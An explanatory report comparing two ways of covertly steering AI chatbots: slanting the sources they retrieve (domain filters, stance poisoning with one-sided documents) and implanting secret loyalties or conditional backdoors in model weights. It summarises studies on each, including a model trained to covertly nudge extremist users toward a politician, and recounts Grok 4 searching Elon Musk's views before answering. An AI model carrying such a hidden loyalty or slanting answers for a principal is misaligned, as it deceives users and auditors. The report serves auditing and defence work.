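# Covert steering of AI chatbots: slanted retrieval compared with weight-level implants

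## Two places to put a slant: what the model learned and what it looks up

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model, a program that generates text. The model's default behavior depends on its weights, numbers set during training on a very large body of text. The weights stay fixed after training, so they contain no information about later events. Many chatbots therefore also use retrieval, which searches the web or a document store and adds selected texts to the model's input before it answers. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

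A searching chatbot's answers can lean to one side because training gave the model a leaning or because the texts it retrieves come mostly from one side. Klonick and DiResta (2026), in *Invisible Source Skew*, describe training and retrieval as distinct pipelines and point out that what a model learned from need not match what it looks up. Someone can influence answers through either pipeline. Doing so for a person's or organization's benefit without telling users, operators or auditors is covert steering, and the beneficiary is the principal. On one view, a careful manipulator would work on the sources and leave the weights alone. Judging that view requires knowing how a searching chatbot works and who controls each part.

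### One question, step by step

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether their city should introduce rent control, a contested question with real evidence on both sides. Four parties can affect the reply: the developer that trains the model, the operator that builds a product on it, the search provider that runs the index of web pages, and the publishers that write those pages. The operator is often a separate company from the developer, but one firm may fill several of these roles, as Google does with Gemini.

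The model has to decide whether to search. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for companies that build on the Claude models, lists recent events, prices and other changeable facts as reasons to search, and established facts as reasons to answer directly. The rent question falls in between, since the economics is established and the city's proposal may be new. The developer shapes the model's decision to search or not in training. The operator can influence it through the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question, and can cap the number of searches. According to *Web search*, OpenAI's equivalent guide for its own models, operators can also require a search. If no search runs, the model answers from its weights alone, and a slant in the sources can't affect the reply.

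Next the model writes its queries, which need not repeat the user's words. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries when it uses an outside search provider, and may send narrower ones after seeing the results. It can also use the user's approximate location and, if memory is on, stored information about them, so a vegan in San Francisco who asks for nearby restaurants may trigger a search for vegan restaurants in that city. For the rent question, a query about housing supply would bring back rather different sources from a query about evictions. The developer has most of the control at this point, and a technical change may have a large effect. Klonick and DiResta relay figures from Promptwatch, an analytics company, showing that the forum site Reddit averaged 3.83% of ChatGPT's citations from 18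 July to 7 August 2026. On 8 August ChatGPT changed how it splits a question into queries, and Reddit's share began to fall the same day. It averaged 0.52% from 14 to 17 August, though nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the change caused the fall.

The queries then go to an index. ChatGPT sometimes relies on outside providers, and in workspaces for companies and universities OpenAI may send queries to Microsoft's Bing. A provider can unintentionally shift another company's answers. In September 2025 Google withdrew a setting that returned 100 results at once, and at roughly the same time Reddit's share of ChatGPT citations fell from about 10% to about 2%. Klonick and DiResta report both events and add that Semrush, another analytics firm, thought the setting was too small a change to explain the drop and suggested that ChatGPT might have rebalanced its sources on purpose. Publishers also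 have some control. A site must admit OpenAI's crawler, the program that collects pages, before ChatGPT can include it in results, and OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT search*, mentions content that partner publishers supply directly.

There is no neutral set of sources to measure a slant against. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) cites a comparison by Grossman and colleagues, who put 11,500 queries to Google's ordinary search, its AI Overviews and Gemini. The average overlap between the lists of sources was below 0.2 on the Jaccard index, which divides the number of sources two lists share by the number that appear in either. The three Google products thus used largely different sources for the same questions, with no sign that anyone intended this.

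Ranking and filtering narrow the candidates. On its help page, OpenAI explains little about ranking beyond citing "multiple factors" intended to help users find relevant and reliable information. It lets operators restrict a search to up to 100 web domains or exclude up to 100, and lets them limit the search to stored copies of pages. Anthropic lets operators list either allowed or blocked domains, but not both at once. With recent versions of Anthropic's search tool, Claude also writes and runs code that discards results it judges irrelevant before it reads the rest, so the model's weights also affect the filtering.

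Only a fraction of what a search finds reaches the model. OpenAI's operators choose a low, medium or high amount of search text. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied one-sided evidence on 210 controversial questions and proposes a remedy that gives the model just five documents: two in favour, two against and one neutral. Anyone who controls two of those documents controls two-fifths of the evidence.

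How the model uses those texts depends on its weights and on the system prompt. In *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026), all 12 tested models preferred some sources and avoided others when they searched for scholarly papers, shopping items and accommodation. The models mostly agreed with each other, and for 10 of the 12 most frequent sources, no model preferred a source that another avoided. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) likewise reports that where models have strong preferences, their rankings of sources correlate strongly. A balanced set of texts on rent control could therefore produce a lopsided answer if the model prefers the outlets on one side.

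Finally, the chatbot shows its citations. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports an average of 14.7 cited sources per answer for ChatGPT, 8.4 for Microsoft's Copilot, 7.9 for Perplexity and 7.3 for Gemini. The model usually consults more sources than it cites, and OpenAI gives operators a separate, longer list of everything consulted. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) traced this narrowing in the live product by recording the queries, the candidate sources and the references ChatGPT kept from the data that its web version streams. Operators decide much of what the user sees. According to *Grounding with Google Search*, Google gives them complete control over how they display sources, and Anthropic lets them omit some blocks of search results from the response they receive. But OpenAI requires clickable citations wherever an operator displays web results.

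### What counts as slanting and what counts as an implant

Yang and colleagues write the system as a retriever R, which draws documents from a collection D to suit a question q, and a generator G, which turns the question and some of those documents into an answer a. Two more letters separate the methods of steering. With w for the weights and s for the system prompt:

a = G(w, s, q, R(q, D))

Retrieval slanting means choosing, ranking, excluding or planting sources so that answers lean a certain way. It leaves w unchanged and acts on R, on D, or on the part of s that governs which sources count. A weight-level implant is a hidden tendency that someone trains into the model. It changes w and may be active all the time or only under some condition.

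Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, define the conditional kind more strictly. The developer or attacker must install it before deployment, and it must make outputs that favour the principal measurably more likely than in the original model, but only when the condition is present. The model must also not reveal the tendency, and the tendency must do harm when active. In their experiment, they trained a finished model further on chosen examples. The principal was a particular politician, and the condition was evidence that the user held extreme views which would help that politician if the user acted on them. The altered model encouraged such users to act and otherwise behaved as a standard assistant.

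Following the formula, an auditor can tell the two methods apart by keeping the weights and replacing the retrieved texts and any instructions about sources with a balanced set. If the slant disappears, it came through retrieval, and if it persists, it came from the weights or from some other part of the system prompt. The test can't show that anyone intended the slant, because ordinary training also leaves biases in w.

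Intent matters for the harder cases. A system prompt that tells the model to disregard certain sources, as xAI's chatbot Grok once had, counts as slanted retrieval. It may look like tampering with the model's judgement, but the weights are unchanged and deleting a sentence undoes it. A system prompt that tells the model to argue against rent control whatever the sources contain belongs to neither method, because it changes neither the weights nor the retrieval, though it may well be covert steering.

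A domain filter is harder to classify from the outside. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a question about the drug semaglutide, with the search restricted to medical and regulatory sites such as PubMed and the World Health Organization, and with Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia blocked. Few people would object to that, but an operator could use the same setting to remove every tenants' organisation from answers on rent control, and the software would treat both requests alike. The second filter is slanting because the operator chose it to tilt the answers, and it's covert if the operator tells nobody. On present evidence, I would not count the Reddit episodes as slanting, since Klonick and DiResta describe routine product decisions with no malign actor.

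An outsider who floods the web with articles, as some propaganda networks do, changes D without access to anyone's settings. The weights stay the same, so this too is slanting. Yang and colleagues define stance poisoning as the injection of factually correct but highly one-sided documents, so a fact-checker who read them one at a time would find no errors. If a developer later trains a new model on a web crawl that includes these articles, they may also alter w. If this produces the hidden tendency the outsider intended, the campaign has created an implant.

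An editorial line, even a strong one, is not covert if the operator declares it to users. A trade union could offer a chatbot that draws only on the union's own publications, and a user who knew this could discount its view of rent control accordingly. An operator who explains the line in a contract with the developer but hides it from users is still steering them covertly.

### Secret loyalty

Most of the literature on hidden influence over AI systems concerns the weights. Its central term, "secret loyalty", comes from Kwon, Lamerton, Draganov and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. They define a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without disclosure of this loyalty to operators, auditors or users. The principal might be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company.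 The paper contrasts secret loyalties with overt ones, such as directives that a developer documents in its model spec, a written account of how the model should behave. It argues that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with overt loyalties, but that secret ones call for technical defences.

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, in which the research organisation Forethought summarises the same paper, adds that someone must have caused the orientation intentionally. It also describes two ways in which loyalties differ. Breadth of activation ranges from responding only to a narrow trigger that the attacker defined, such as a password, to continuously assessing the situation for chances to help the principal. Breadth of action ranges from one pre-specified act to whatever the model judges useful in the circumstances. Lamerton and Roger's model is narrow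 in both. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* describes a model close to the broad end of both, which pursues a hidden goal all the time, needs no password, and uses its full strategic awareness to do so.

Kwon and colleagues' definition does not specify where the loyalty is located. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* is more restrictive and makes the principal's ability to train the AI to be loyal a condition of catastrophic harm. Under Kwon and colleagues' looser definition, a chatbot with secretly slanted sources would qualify as a whole system, even though the model inside it would favour nobody if the sources changed. One of their examples involves both the model and its sources. Grok 4 systematically consulted the views of Elon Musk, the head of xAI, before answering some politically sensitive questions, which xAI described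 as unintended. The model's own dispositions led it to consult Musk's views, which then influenced its answers. Had xAI deliberately trained this habit and concealed it, the result would have been an implant that worked through retrieval.

Slanted retrieval can reach only part of this space. A slant may be active on every search or only on searches about one topic, but its action is always to tilt what the model reads and hence what it tells the user. Slanted articles on rent control do not give a model the goal of helping landlords, so it won't look for other ways to serve them. A principal who wants a model to sabotage code or pass its loyalty on to its successors would need something in the weights. The two methods can therefore be compared fairly only where the aim is to influence answers.

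### The argument for slanting

For that aim, the case that a covert manipulator would prefer the sources rests on five premises.

1. Slanting is strong enough to be worth doing. Researchers can measure this with a stance score. Yang and colleagues had a separate model mark each answer as in favour (+1), neutral (0) or against (−1), left out refusals, and took the average, which lies between −1 and +1.
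2. People seldom notice it. The citations are real, and every individual claim may be true.
3. It is deniable. Companies filter and re-rank sources every day for reasons of quality, cost or law, and any of these could explain a suspicious change.
4. It is quick to reverse and easy to target. A changed setting can be changed back, and it can apply to some questions or places and not to others.
5. It is free of training traces. There are no doctored training examples to find, and the weights are the ones that everybody has already inspected.

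If all five hold, it seems to follow that a principal who wants to steer answers secretly would slant the sources and leave the weights alone. An auditor who accepted this would check retrieval first.

Premises (1) and (2) may conflict, because a heavier slant moves answers further but also makes the reading list more obviously one-sided. More importantly, each premise may hold for some actors and fail for others. Premises (3) and (4) are about the controller, meaning the developer or operator who can change a deployed product's retrieval settings. An outsider who has flooded the web can't quickly call back articles that crawlers have already copied, and can't explain the slant as a routine product decision. Most operators who rent a model from its developer have little access to the weights, so if they slant the sources, that isn't evidence of which method they would prefer. The developer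 is the one party with ready access to both the weights and the retrieval settings, and so has a real choice between the two methods.

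## How far slanted sources move an answer

Of the five premises, the easiest to test is that slanting is strong enough to be worth doing. An experimenter can change the documents, leave the weights alone and count how many answers change sides. The overall effect depends on both how far answers shift when they draw on sources and how many answers draw on sources at all. The common view that slanting works but is weaker than an implant doesn't separate the two. Most of the evidence is about the size of the shift, which can be large.

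### True but one-sided documents

The most direct measurement is the stance-poisoning experiment that Yang and colleagues published in October 2026. They used 210 questions, five on each of 42 controversial topics, such as whether shops should sell birth control without a prescription. Their document store held about 52,000 texts, with genuine arguments on both sides. They then made two slanted versions of the store, one by adding only documents in favour of the position in question and the other by adding only documents against it. A language model wrote these additions from real source passages. Two people checked 252 of the 588 additions and found that every one made claims its sources supported and argued plainly for one side.

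For a topic with N genuine documents and n added slanted ones, the slanted share is n / (N + n). The researchers added two, four, five or seven documents per topic, which gave average shares of 6.4%, 11.9%, 14.4% and 18.9%. These percentages count only the documents that argue about the topic. Even at the highest level, the added documents made up less than 0.6% of the whole store.

For each question, the retriever passed its five top-ranked documents to Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, which wrote an answer of three to five sentences. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini then labelled the answer for the stance score, which in symbols is:

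s = (1/|Q′|) Σ v(a_q), where v(a_q) is +1, 0 or −1

Q′ leaves out refusals and blocked answers, because counting them as zero would make a model that refuses more often look more balanced.

| Slanted share of the documents on a topic | Score with additions in favour | Score with additions against |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

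Every score is in the direction of the slant, and every 95% confidence interval excludes zero. At the smallest share, the interval for additions in favour excludes zero only narrowly, running from +0.014 to +0.215. With no additions, the score was +0.043.

At the highest share, the average scores for the two slanted stores differ by 0.373 + 0.325 = 0.698. Moving one answer from "against" to "neutral", or from "neutral" to "in favour", changes the total score by one, so over 1,000 answers the gap equals 698 such steps, or 349 full reversals. We can't tell from the average how many answers moved one step and how many moved two. But no answer can move more than two steps, so at least 349 in every 1,000 must have had a different label depending on which store the model read.

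That comparison is between two opposite slants, but a principal pushes only one way. Measured from the unslanted store, the shift was +0.330 in one direction and −0.368 in the other. By the same reasoning, at least 165 answers in 1,000 changed in the first case and at least 184 in the second. Experiments on users are needed to test whether a changed answer changes the reader's mind.

Part of the effect arose before the model read anything. When the added documents made up 18.9% of those on a topic, additions in favour accounted for an average of 1.743 of the five documents the model read (35%), and additions against accounted for 1.424 (28%). The retriever ranks documents by relevance, regardless of which side they take, so it does not counteract a slant.

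The experiment's prompt may have inflated the numbers. It required the model to answer "using ONLY the retrieved documents" and to ground every claim in them, and it forbade refusing or calling the documents insufficient. A general chatbot has no such rules, so it can add what it learned in training, point out that its sources all come from one side, or decline to take a position. The answers were also limited to three to five sentences, which left little room to cover both sides. The figures probably apply better to a product that answers only from its operator's own documents than to ChatGPT with web search. Yang and colleagues also note that they tested only English questions from one source, one retriever, and additions written by a model.

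In another respect the experiment may understate what a controller could do. It models an outsider who can add documents but can't remove any, so genuine arguments for the other side always stayed in the store. A controller who filters by domain can remove them. The scores also showed no sign of levelling off at the highest share.

### Why some models move further than others

Yang and colleagues repeated the test at the 18.9% share with four more models, each from a different company, using the same questions and retrieved documents.

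| Model | Additions in favour | Additions against | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.373 | −0.325 | 0.698 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.370 | −0.424 | 0.794 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +0.435 | −0.353 | 0.788 |
| Llama-4-Maverick-17B | +0.495 | −0.314 | 0.809 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.318 | −0.095 | 0.413 |

Four of the five models have similar gaps, between 0.7 and 0.8. The exception, Google's Gemma, followed added documents that argued in favour about as readily as the others did, but hardly moved when they argued against. It also lost the most answers to refusals and content filters, up to 18 of 210 in one condition. Gemma may lean towards "yes" before it reads any documents, but this is unconfirmed because the researchers measured a score without added documents only for Claude.

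A simple equation makes the guess more precise. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, controlled the political lean of each document in a model's reading and recorded how the answers leaned. They scored both on a scale from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), and fitted:

R = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + w_kE_k + L + ε

R is the average lean of the answers. E₁ is the average lean of the document in first place, E₂ that of the second, and so on. Each w measures how strongly the model responds to the document in the corresponding place. L is the model's own lean, and ε is the error. Slanting the sources changes the E terms. An implant that is always active would most naturally change L, though it could also change the w terms by making the model respond more strongly to certain material.

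When tested on mixtures of documents that were not used to fit it, the equation explained between 90% and 99% of the variation in the political lean of answers. It did worse on a parallel test about gender when the model read five documents, and it predicted well in 17 of the 24 combinations of topic, model and number of documents. Each document mattered less as the number of documents grew. The four models were small and open, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and each had to choose between a liberal and a conservative answer. The relationship may be less tidy in real answers, which can be hedged.

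If something like this equation holds more widely, the same slant can look strong on one model and weak on another. Sources that slant against the model's own lean have to cancel L before they push the answer past neutral, while sources that slant the same way add to it. Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen's liberal lean was so strong that choosing documents might never fully correct it.

A model's own lean can also appear in an answer that is supposed to follow its source. In *Directional Hallucinations*, Wang, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) gave four models 21,727 American political news articles, one at a time, with a question to answer from the article alone. Most sentences in the answers were supported by the article, but 7.8% of GPT-4o mini's and 21.3% of DeepSeek 7B Chat's were not. When the article came from a right-leaning outlet, a classifier labeled 63.2% of the unsupported sentences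 as left-leaning. For GPT-4o mini, that works out to about one sentence in twenty that was both unsupported and left-leaning. The classifier was only moderately accurate and had to label every sentence left or right, so the direction is more trustworthy than the exact figure.

### Undoing the shift

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose a five-document mix, which acts directly on the E terms. A small classifier sorts 20 candidate documents by side, and if a group has too few, the system searches further down the ranking. An added instruction tells the model that its documents may be unbalanced and that it should weigh the strongest evidence on each side.

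At the 18.9% share, the balanced selection and the instruction together brought the score from +0.373 down to +0.024, and from −0.325 up to +0.019. The selection accounted for most of the change. Alone, it left scores of +0.153 and +0.038, while the instruction alone, which warns about missing arguments but does not supply them, left +0.256 and −0.291. The four other models also ended close to zero, with scores of +0.045 to +0.063 when the additions were in favour. At the 6.4% share there was little to correct, and the improvement was too small to rule out chance.

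The balanced selection worked by controlling how many documents took each side, rather than by catching the planted ones. With additions in favour, an average of 1.181 of the five documents were still planted, compared with 1.743 before. A standard method that picks documents with dissimilar content admitted fewer planted documents than the balanced selection in both stores. Yet with additions against, it left a score of −0.148, compared with +0.038 for the balanced selection. This is convenient for auditors, because they can count the documents on each side without proving that anyone planted them.

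The method found no neutral documents in 10 of 420 cases because the store had none. In one case about voting machines, the classifier marked two documents as opposed because they were harshly worded, though they were criticising online voting. As a result, the model received four documents in favour, one neutral and none against. A more basic difficulty is that somebody has to decide which questions should get two documents a side. Yang and colleagues chose questions with no widely accepted answer. Enforcing balance would itself slant the answer to a question where the evidence strongly favours one side.

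The balancing step also sits between the retriever and the model, so the operator decides whether to install it. It can protect an honest operator from outsiders who flood the web with slanted pages, but it can't stop an operator who wants the slant.

### When arguments fail or backfire

*MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) avoids some of the doubts about Yang and colleagues' prompt. It uses 107 contested issues from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, with about 1,000 human-written arguments and quotations for one side or the other. Each prompt named an issue, stated the two positions and told the model to choose A or B. The question included no instruction to rely on the supplied arguments, so the model could stick to what it had learned. But it had to pick a side, which a chatbot normally doesn't have to do.

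The researchers compared giving models no arguments, arguments for one side only, a three-to-one mixture, and an equal number for each side. They used six neutral wordings and ran each prompt 15 times. They tested Claude Opus 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two sizes of Llama 3.1 on all 107 issues. They tested GPT-4o, Grok 3 and their smaller versions on only the ten issues where the first five models disagreed most. Newer models have since replaced all nine, so the results are better evidence of how arguments can influence a chatbot than of how today's chatbots respond.

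On some issues, the arguments supplied almost entirely determined the answer. Without any arguments, Claude 3.5 Haiku split evenly on whether historic statues should come down. It favoured removal every time when given only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97.2% of the time when given only arguments against. The effect was uneven when the arguments were mixed three to one. The model favoured removal 93.3% of the time when most arguments supported it, but opposed removal only 59.4% of the time when most were against it.

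A single dissenting argument could undo a slant. When Llama 3.1 405B read only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, it always opposed the law. When one argument in favour was added, it opposed the law only 6.7% of the time. For eight of the nine models, a single argument moved the result by more than 50 percentage points on at least one issue. Dissenting documents are therefore a bigger obstacle for an outsider who can only add documents than for a controller who can exclude them.

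Many of the models' starting positions were nearly fixed. Five models were tested on 107 issues and four on ten, for a total of 575 model-issue pairs. In 222 of these pairs (38.6%), the model took the same side at least 95% of the time when it had no arguments to read. On 21 issues, all five fully tested models did this and agreed with each other. For example, they all counted golf as a sport and opposed banning books in schools. A fixed starting position doesn't prove that arguments can't move a model, but each of these five models had issues on which even one-sided arguments made no difference.

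Slanted arguments sometimes moved answers in the opposite direction. Llama 3.1 8B became 12.2 percentage points more favourable to a ban on TikTok after reading only arguments against one. These reversals were usually small. They occurred on 13 issues for Claude 3.5 Haiku, averaging 1.1 points, and on four for Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaging 2.9. Claude Opus 4 had 26, but Triedman and Shmatikov attribute most of these to the model often refusing to answer when it was given no arguments. A principal who cares about one issue can't assume that slanted sources will move the answer in the intended direction, whatever the average effect over a hundred issues.

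The benchmark's summary score could make models look more resistant to slanted sources than they are. It counts only changes large enough to flip a model's majority answer, and it gives the most weight to flips that occur when the arguments are balanced. The five fully tested models scored between 5.19 and 7.14 on a scale of 0 to 100. By the formula, a model that began unanimous, always joined the side with more arguments and held its position when they were equal would score only 33. The results on individual issues are more informative for judging the effect of slanted sources.

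Models given documents also answered questions they would otherwise have declined. With no arguments in its input, Claude Opus 4 refused to take a side on gun control in 83.3% of trials. When it was given arguments, even evenly balanced ones, it stopped refusing. Zhao and colleagues found a similar effect in Gemma 2, which declined 89% of their political questions with no documents and 15.5% with one. Retrieval may therefore weaken a model's training to stay out of politics, so that slanted documents determine answers the model would not otherwise have given.

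### A narrow source list that did not do the job

Truth Search AI provides evidence from a live product. Trump Media & Technology Group, which owns Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, launched the search chatbot in August 2025 using technology from the company Perplexity. One strand of original reporting examined the chatbot's sources, and another examined its answers.

For *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources*, Axios reporters put the same seven questions to Truth Social's Truth Search AI and to Perplexity's public website at about the same time. Fox News was the most common source, or the only one, in all seven of Truth Search AI's answers. Its other sources were Fox Business, the Washington Times and the Epoch Times. The public version cited Wikipedia, Reddit, NPR and Politico, among others, and the two versions had no source in common. Even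 so, most of their answers were similar.

Harwell (2025), in *New chatbot on Trump’s Truth Social platform keeps contradicting him*, tested the chatbot for the Washington Post. Many of its answers linked to conservative outlets, yet it described tariffs as a tax on Americans, rejected the claim that the 2020 election was stolen and called Trump's allegations of widespread fraud baseless. Asked for the best president, it said Barack Obama had the highest favourability among living presidents, citing a Fox News article. It did agree with Trump about the importance of AI.

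Later checks found similar results. According to The Independent, the news site The Bulwark asked the chatbot five questions and found that it disputed Trump's claims about tariffs, the 2020 election and the Capitol riot. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Going Nuclear* (2026) reports that when one of the magazine's writers asked for the latest news on the war with Iran in May 2026, all ten sources the chatbot cited were from Fox News.

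Nobody outside Trump Media has confirmed how it chose the sources. A Perplexity spokesman told Harwell that Truth Social had used a feature that limits which websites the tool relies on, then corrected himself and said it probably had, since Perplexity doesn't see what its customers do with the software. Trump Media did not respond to Axios's questions. It is therefore unclear whether the narrow list was meant to tilt the answers.

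If it was, there are several possible reasons why it had so little effect. The Obama answer suggests one: an outlet with a strong editorial line still prints polls, court rulings and crime statistics, so a filter that selects outlets doesn't necessarily select conclusions. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, every added document argued for one side of the topic the user asked about. Most of the reporters' questions also concerned events on the public record, while Yang and colleagues asked about disputes with no accepted answer. The model's weights may have contributed too, since it had learned about the 2020 election long before anyone restricted its sources. Outsiders can't tell how much each of these mattered. A handful of questions put to a test version can't settle how the chatbot treats open policy disputes, where one-sided sources would have more influence.

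### Strength and reach beside an implant

No study at hand tests slanted sources and an implant on the same questions. Researchers could train a lean into one copy of a model, leave another copy alone, and have both answer a set such as Yang and colleagues' 210 questions with search off, with balanced documents and with slanted ones. A stance score for each condition would put the two methods on the same scale. Without such a study, a comparison has to combine results from different models and tasks. Lamerton and Roger's activation rates, for instance, measure how often an altered model encourages harmful acts, and they don't convert into a stance score.

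Ordinary training gives some idea of how firmly training can fix a position in a model's weights. In 222 of Triedman and Shmatikov's 575 pairs, the model's answers were almost unanimous without it reading anything, although nobody is known to have planted those views. They also cite Feng and colleagues' finding that training a model on politically biased text shifts its outputs. Deliberate training could presumably produce equally firm answers on an issue the principal chose. The largest stance score in the stance-poisoning experiment was +0.495, well short of unanimity. An implant is therefore the stronger method when a chatbot answers from memory.

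When the chatbot searches, the implant's advantage is less certain, because the sources also affect the model's own lean. With no documents, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.72 on Zhao and colleagues' political questions, a strong liberal lean. With five documents from a fairly balanced store, it scored −0.25, and Qwen went from −0.80 to −0.42. The documents removed about two-thirds of Llama's lean and about half of Qwen's. These were ordinary biases in small models, and the prompt told the models to answer from the supplied text. An implant that taught a model to discount unwelcome sources would probably hold up better. But if someone puts an ordinary lean into the weights and leaves the sources alone, the sources may dilute it.

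The methods differ more clearly in how many answers they can affect. The average effect of slanted sources on an issue is roughly the share of questions that trigger a search, multiplied by the shift when a search runs. If a chatbot hypothetically searched for half of the questions on a topic, the gap of 0.698 between opposite slants would shrink to 0.349 over all its answers on that topic. The comparison below is based on how the systems work, not on measured search rates.

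| Situation | Slanted sources | Implant in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot searches and the sources disagree | Can shift the answer | Can shift the answer, though the sources may dilute it |
| The chatbot searches and all sources agree | Little to work with | Can still shift the answer |
| The chatbot answers from memory | No effect | Can shift the answer |
| The chatbot writes code or acts for the user | Only where the work depends on retrieved texts | Can affect any of it |
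| The operator switches to another model | Carries over | Stays behind with the old weights |

In the rent control example from the previous section, suppose the principal is an association of landlords. With slanted sources, a tenant who asks whether the city should adopt rent control may get a discouraging answer. If the same tenant then asks for help with a letter about a broken boiler, the chatbot may write it without searching, in which case the slanted sources have no effect. An implant could still soften that letter, and it could also affect a contract the chatbot drafts or the code it writes for a housing office.

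Slanted sources can affect a chatbot's actions as well as its answers. Some chatbots now act as agents, carrying out tasks such as comparing products and placing orders. An agent that relies on slanted reviews to choose a supplier will spend the user's money on the one those reviews favor.

Slanted retrieval also has little effect on questions with a single answer. Every reliable source gives the same date for a council vote, so choosing among them doesn't change the answer. The principal would have to plant a false document, which a fact-checker could catch. An implant could make the model misstate the date whatever it read, but that would be about as easy to catch.

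A slanted document store can keep working after an operator upgrades its chatbot or changes supplier, whereas an operator who moves to another company's model loses an implant, because the implant belongs to one set of weights. All five models in Yang and colleagues' experiment, each from a different company, shifted in the direction of the same documents. Triedman and Shmatikov found that arguments that persuaded one model tended to persuade others, with a median correlation of 0.722 between models of the same family and 0.511 between families, though Gemini 2.0 Flash had little in common with the rest.

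## What users and outsiders can see

Slanted retrieval leaves a list of links on the screen and a weight-level implant does not. Whether this makes slanting easier to catch depends on whether people can see only the sources the chatbot cites, or also how it selected them, and whether they notice that an answer leans. Citations show only the sources used, but a chatbot can also show what it searched for, what came back and what it passed over.

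A tenant who asks a chatbot about rent control might get a reply with five links, four of them to pages that argue against it. She can open all five, but she can't see whether the search found twenty pages with ten on each side, or whether the operator had blocked every tenants' organisation beforehand. Even a full list of search results wouldn't show her the blocked sites, because the filter keeps them out of the results.

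### A list of links is not a record of the search

Some answers list no sources. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations*, collected 158,099 answers over 90 days, most of them to 651 questions about home internet service in the United States. On those questions, 30.8% of ChatGPT's answers, 15.6% of Gemini's and 95.8% of Perplexity's had no citation. The researchers used small models without a system prompt through the API, the interface that software uses to reach a model, so the products that people use may behave quite differently. ChatGPT cited only 2.0 pages per answer here, far fewer than in the audit for *Synthetic Sources?*, which used questions on politics, health and the environment asked through the ordinary user interface.

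*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb et al., 2026) notes that in April 2025 Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, highlighted at most three sources on a desktop computer. On a phone, they might show none until the user asked for more.

Readers also can't tell much from a link about how the model used the page. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) measured how often systems that write research reports open the pages they cite. Two models with OpenAI's search tool opened between 9% and 30% of them, depending on the model and the set of questions. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5 opened between 0.2% and 3.5%. For the other links, the models relied on the text that the search returned. Some search results were encrypted, so the researchers couldn't measure how much of each page a model had received.

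Chen and Koudas saw more of the selection by replaying their questions through the API, which returned the queries, the ranked pages and the pages the model finally cited. ChatGPT cited only pages that its own search had retrieved. Among pages of the same website, retrieval explained 32% of the variation in citations, while the pages' content and design explained 2.8%. Much of what decides a citation therefore happens before the model writes its answer, and the reader can't see it. She can't reconstruct it by typing her question into Google or Bing, because ChatGPT writes new queries for every answer and its results rarely matched theirs. A replay may not reconstruct it either, since the search on that run may differ from the one behind the answer she received.

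The citations also don't account for everything in the answer. In ChatGPT's answers, 46% of brand mentions had no supporting page. Those names came from the model's training. An implant could also add a recommendation or a doubt to an answer that lists fair sources. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), in its review of earlier audits, also cautions against treating displayed citations as a complete record of retrieval.

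### Grok 4's searches for Musk's views

In July 2025, users of xAI's Grok 4 could see part of how it selected sources, because it displayed a summary of its reasoning while it worked, including the text of its searches. In the weblog post *Grok*, Willison (2025), an independent AI researcher, describes asking it which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanding a one-word answer. The display showed Grok searching the web for Elon Musk's stance, then searching the social network X for posts from Musk's account that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. In the displayed reasoning, Grok cited Musk's influence as the reason for consulting him. The searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts, and Grok answered "Israel".

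Other users found the same thing. According to the news report *Grok searches for Elon Musk's opinion before answering tough questions*, the data scientist Jeremy Howard counted 64 citations in one answer on the conflict, 54 of them about Musk. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes similar searches on abortion, American immigration policy and the First Amendment. A question about the best type of mango did not lead Grok to search for Musk's views.

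The behaviour varied. One user saw Grok search for its own earlier statements instead of Musk's and then answer "Palestine". The wording of the question also mattered. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom Grok supported, Grok ran three web searches and two searches of X, then ignored the one-word limit and wrote a long reply with a table of arguments for each side.

The system prompt that Grok repeated on request didn't mention Musk, though the prompt was the most obvious possible cause. It contained an instruction to look for sources representing all parties when a question was controversial. Willison guessed that the model had connected Grok with xAI and xAI with Musk, and he thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended this. xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. It said that when asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has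 no opinion, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company.

xAI changed the instructions first. By 13 July it had added a comment to the system prompt saying that this was not the policy it wanted for a truth-seeking AI and that a fix to the underlying model was on its way. Two days later it published a new rule, under which answers must come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Willison (2025) also records a second change, which told the model to avoid searching the web or X when users asked about its own identity or preferences. Grok had searched for its surname, having none, and had picked up a joke that called it "MechaHitler".

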